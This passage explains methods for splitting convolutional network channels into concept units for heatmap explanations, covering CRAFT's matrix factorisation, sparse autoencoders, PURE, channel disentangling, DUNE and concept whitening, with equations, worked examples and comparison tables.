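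$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\; \tfrac12 \left\lVert A - U W^\top \right\rVert_F^2$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries, so the method minimises the total squared error. Each column of $W$ is a direction, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each direction in a crop. Since neither matrix may have negative entries, directions can only add to one another. This technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, suits activations that have passed through a ReLU. It also depends on the original channels, because rotating them would produce negative activations and so change which factorisations are possible.

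The individual heatmaps in *CRAFT* show which pixels led the network to detect a concept, even if that concept barely affected the class score. Fel and colleagues measure importance separately, by randomly turning down the concepts and recording how much of the resulting variation in the output depends on each one. This captures interactions between concepts, which a single gradient misses. But because variance has no sign, a concept that strongly lowered the score would also rank as important.

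In one example, a ResNet-50 misclassified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts seemed to be dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when shovelling snow. A single heatmap over the astronaut wouldn't have suggested that explanation.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict a model's decisions on new images. The scores below are the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had seen no explanations, so a score of 1 means no benefit:

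| Task | Grad-CAM | Concepts only | Concepts with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.34 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Types of leaf | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Predicting decisions is a better test than judging how reasonable an explanation looks. Concepts clearly helped in the husky and wolf task, which was designed to expose a biased model. Their advantage was small for leaves, where two older pixel-level methods reached 1.13. None of these explanations helped with foxes.

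The choice of layer also matters, and Grad-CAM normally uses the last one. Fel and colleagues argue that late layers blend concepts because those layers serve to separate classes, so they split unclear concepts again using an earlier layer. They showed participants five crops and asked which one came from a different concept. With the finer concepts, accuracy rose from 61% to 67% among lay people and from 70% to 75% among experts, though the experts' improvement could have been chance (p = 0.18).

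### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for more directions than the layer has channels, which makes it a natural tool if the layer stores its features in superposition. Cirillo and colleagues give the standard form. For an activation vector $x$, the network computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises

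$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises the total activity of the new features, so that only a few are active at once. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction $d_m$ in the formula for dividing a heatmap, and $x - \hat{x}$ is the leftover $e_{ij}$. A larger $\lambda$ usually gives fewer active features and a larger leftover.

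In a convolutional network, each position in each image supplies one vector for training a sparse autoencoder. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, studied the network's early layers, sampling ten positions from each ImageNet training image and training on 5 billion activations in total. InceptionV1 runs filters of several sizes in parallel branches. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, used autoencoder features from later layers to study what the branches specialise in.

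Many of the extra features can be useless. Bozoukov cites an autoencoder with 34 million features, of which only 12 million ever activated. The features also may not include the concept someone wants to find, as Cirillo and colleagues point out. If no feature stands for "wheel", the evidence from wheels will be spread over other features or end up in the leftover.

### Splitting a channel by what feeds it

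If a channel responds to both cats and cars, it probably detects them through different channels in the layer before. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *PURE* to sort a channel's images. For each of the 100 images that activate the channel most, they multiply every activation in the previous layer by the gradient of the channel's activation. This gives a list of how much each earlier channel contributed. A clustering algorithm then divides the lists into groups, usually two, and each group becomes a "virtual" unit.

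The images for one ResNet-50 channel separated into a lipstick group and a wild boar group. For a ResNet-101, the images within each group were more alike, as measured by CLIP, than when Dreyer and colleagues clustered them by the activations of the channel's own layer. But the algorithm always returns the number of groups it is set to find, so it divides even a channel with one meaning. The method also leaves the network unchanged and only matches a new photograph to the nearest group, so a photograph with both a cat and a car would get one label for the channel's whole map.

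Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, split channels within the network itself. They looked for channels in a ResNet-50 that mattered to two ImageNet classes but drew on different earlier channels for each. They replaced one such channel, which served both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", with two new channels, each without the connections that mattered mainly for the other class. The connections kept in both new channels were then counted twice, so they subtracted a third channel containing those connections to reproduce the original exactly.

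Hesse and colleagues split each channel they selected into two new ones, one for each class in a pair. Averaged over all the split channels, the new channel for the class in the picture had 114% or 125% of the original's activation, depending on the class, and the other had −9% or −21%. This separates the two classes cleanly, but they needed class labels to find the split, and they measured it on the same pairs of classes they used to find it. A channel that separates clocks from cauliflowers might still respond to several things within each class.

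### How DUNE makes the parts add up

DUNE removes the need for labels and for a residual channel. Before the ReLU, a channel with incoming weights $W$ and bias $\beta$ has the value $W^\top q + \beta$, where $q$ holds the previous layer's activations at that position. The contribution vector is

$$c = W \odot q$$

meaning that each weight is multiplied by its own input. The entries of $c$ plus the bias therefore add up exactly to the channel's value. The procedure has four steps:

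1. Collect the positions, over a large set of images, where the channel is most active.
2. Compute the contribution vector at each position, scale it to length 1 and cluster the vectors. The clustering algorithm chooses the number of clusters and can leave a channel whole.
3. Create one subunit per cluster. An earlier channel that contributes clearly more to one cluster gives its entire weight to that subunit. If several clusters share it, they split the weight equally.
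4. Divide the bias in the same way and add the subunits together to recover the original value.

Suppose a channel receives fur, metal and brightness with weights of 2, 3 and 1, and has no bias. A cat supplies inputs of 2, 0 and 1, so the contributions are 4, 0 and 1. A car supplies 0, 1 and 1, which contribute 0, 3 and 1. Fur goes to the cat subunit, metal goes to the car subunit, and they share brightness:

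| Image | Original channel | Cat subunit | Car subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Car | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The sums are exact for every image, including images not used in the clustering. Both subunits respond to brightness, so the separation is only approximate.

Grad-CAM usually reads a channel's values after the ReLU, which complicates splitting its heatmap between subunits. If one subunit has a value of 3 and the other −5, their sum is −2, and the ReLU sets the channel to zero. An exact split of the heatmap must then set both parts to zero. Wherever the channel is active, the parts add up without correction. A ResNet also adds the block's input just before the ReLU, so that input needs its own share of the heatmap.

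Splitting a channel also leaves both parts with the channel's original weight, because they feed into the same sum. In the cat network, channel 1 would split into a face part and a wheel part, each with a weight of 1, while channel 2 would still respond to wheels with a weight of −1. A list of parts would then show wheels as a reason both for and against "cat". A reader would have to add the two wheel maps together to see that wheels make no difference. The earlier change of basis avoided this by giving wheels a weight of 0.

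### Are the new units easier to predict?

The most useful test in *DUNE* is Oikarinen and Weng's, which correlates all of a unit's activations, including weak ones, with predictions based on a single concept. The table compares DUNE with three kinds of sparse autoencoder on two networks, DINOv2 (a vision transformer) and ConvNeXtV2 (a convolutional network).

| Units | DINOv2: correlation | DINOv2: accuracy | ConvNeXtV2: correlation | ConvNeXtV2: accuracy | ConvNeXtV2: variation captured |
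|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.105 | 84.3% | 0.182 | 86.74% | 100% |
| DUNE | 0.341 | 84.3% | 0.185 | 86.74% | 100% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 0.300 | 82.1% | 0.298 | 86.70% | 84.8% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 0.330 | 81.3% | 0.191 | 86.66% | 73.9% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 0.318 | 82.9% | 0.330 | 86.69% | 84.0% |

On DINOv2, DUNE more than tripled the correlation without any loss of accuracy. Having more units explains only part of the gain, since splitting each unit's weights at random raised the correlation only to 0.134. On ConvNeXtV2, the correlation rose by 0.003, less than the variation between runs, so the overall behaviour of DUNE's parts was no easier to predict. The top images for each part did become more similar to one another, rising from 9.9 to 32.7 out of 100 on a separate measure.

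This result comes from only one convolutional network, and an unusual one for this test. Like the ConvNeXt that Godfrey and colleagues tested, it has no ReLU at the end of its blocks to favour single channels. The result could differ for a ResNet or VGG, the networks that people usually explain with Grad-CAM.

The autoencoders lost less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on ConvNeXtV2 while missing at least 15% of the variation in the activations. A small accuracy loss therefore doesn't show how large the leftover heatmap is for a particular photograph. That depends on whether the missing part lies in directions that matter for the class, so the leftover heatmap has to be calculated and shown for each explanation.

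*DUNE* tested whether an image-captioning model uses the units that seem to stand for a concept. It switched off the units that made the model favour the answer "yes" to questions such as whether a picture contained a cake. With DUNE's subunits switched off, 69% of the new captions no longer mentioned the target object, compared with 19% for original units chosen in the same way. But the captions kept only 56% of the other objects they had named, compared with 78% for the original units. The subunits clearly affect what the model describes, though many of them affect more than one object.

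An exact split takes a lot of computing to set up. Splitting one layer of DINOv2 took 26 to 30 hours on a single GPU, although the split network took only about 17% longer to run than the original. The method also handles each channel separately, so several subunits may represent the same concept, and someone still has to recognise those subunits and add up their maps.

### Training the channels to separate concepts

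Another option is to train the network so that its channels separate concepts better. Concept whitening (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) replaces a normalisation layer with one that removes the correlations between channels, then rotates the channels so that chosen axes respond most strongly to example pictures of chosen concepts. Interpretable convolutional networks (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2018) add a training penalty that pushes each channel in a late layer towards a single compact peak on images of one category.

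There is no leftover here, because the channels themselves are the units, and the Grad-CAM formula applies as usual. However, the heatmap now explains a different network, whose total map may differ from the original network's, so this approach can't show why an existing classifier made a decision.

Chen and colleagues reported that concept whitening didn't reduce accuracy. This is plausible, since Bau and colleagues' network learned almost equally well from rotated channels. Forcing each channel to have one compact peak is more restrictive than whitening. A compact peak suits a dog's head better than spread-out evidence such as grass or the colour of the sky, so a network that relies on such evidence could lose accuracy.

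Removing correlations between channels can make them less accurate as concept detectors. Beds and pillows often appear together, so accurate detectors for them should be correlated. If training forces the two channels to be uncorrelated, at least one of them must respond to something other than the presence of its concept.

### How much depends on the settings?

The number of units can change which method looks best, even on the same network. On DINOv2, with four times as many units as the original layer, four kinds of autoencoder all had higher correlations than DUNE, and the best reached 0.40 against DUNE's 0.29. With eight times as many, DUNE was narrowly ahead. With the largest number of units, DUNE scored 0.36 and the best autoencoder 0.30.

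Results also vary with the random seed. *DUNE* reports how closely the directions from repeated runs on the same DINOv2 data matched. The average similarity was 13% for a basic sparse autoencoder, 77% for a relative of the factorisation used in *CRAFT*, and 87% for the Archetypal autoencoder, designed to be stable. DUNE scored 92%, but it has no random starting point, so its runs tested only small variations in the clustering. Principal component analysis, a classical method that finds the directions of greatest variation, scored 100%, but its units were much harder to predict from a concept than DUNE's, so consistency across runs doesn't guarantee readable units.

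If the directions differ from run to run, the total heatmap stays the same as long as each version includes the leftover that its directions don't capture. Only the way the heatmap is divided among them changes. Wheels might account for most of a "police van" decision in one run, and windows in another. Repeating the decomposition with several seeds and numbers of units would show which shares stay about the same.

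Every method still needs an outside source for the concept names. Zhou and colleagues use a fixed dictionary, Hesse and colleagues use ImageNet classes, and people labelled the illustrated subunits in *DUNE* by hand. Even for DINOv2, where DUNE worked best, a correlation of 0.34 means one concept accounts for only about 12% of a typical subunit's variation.
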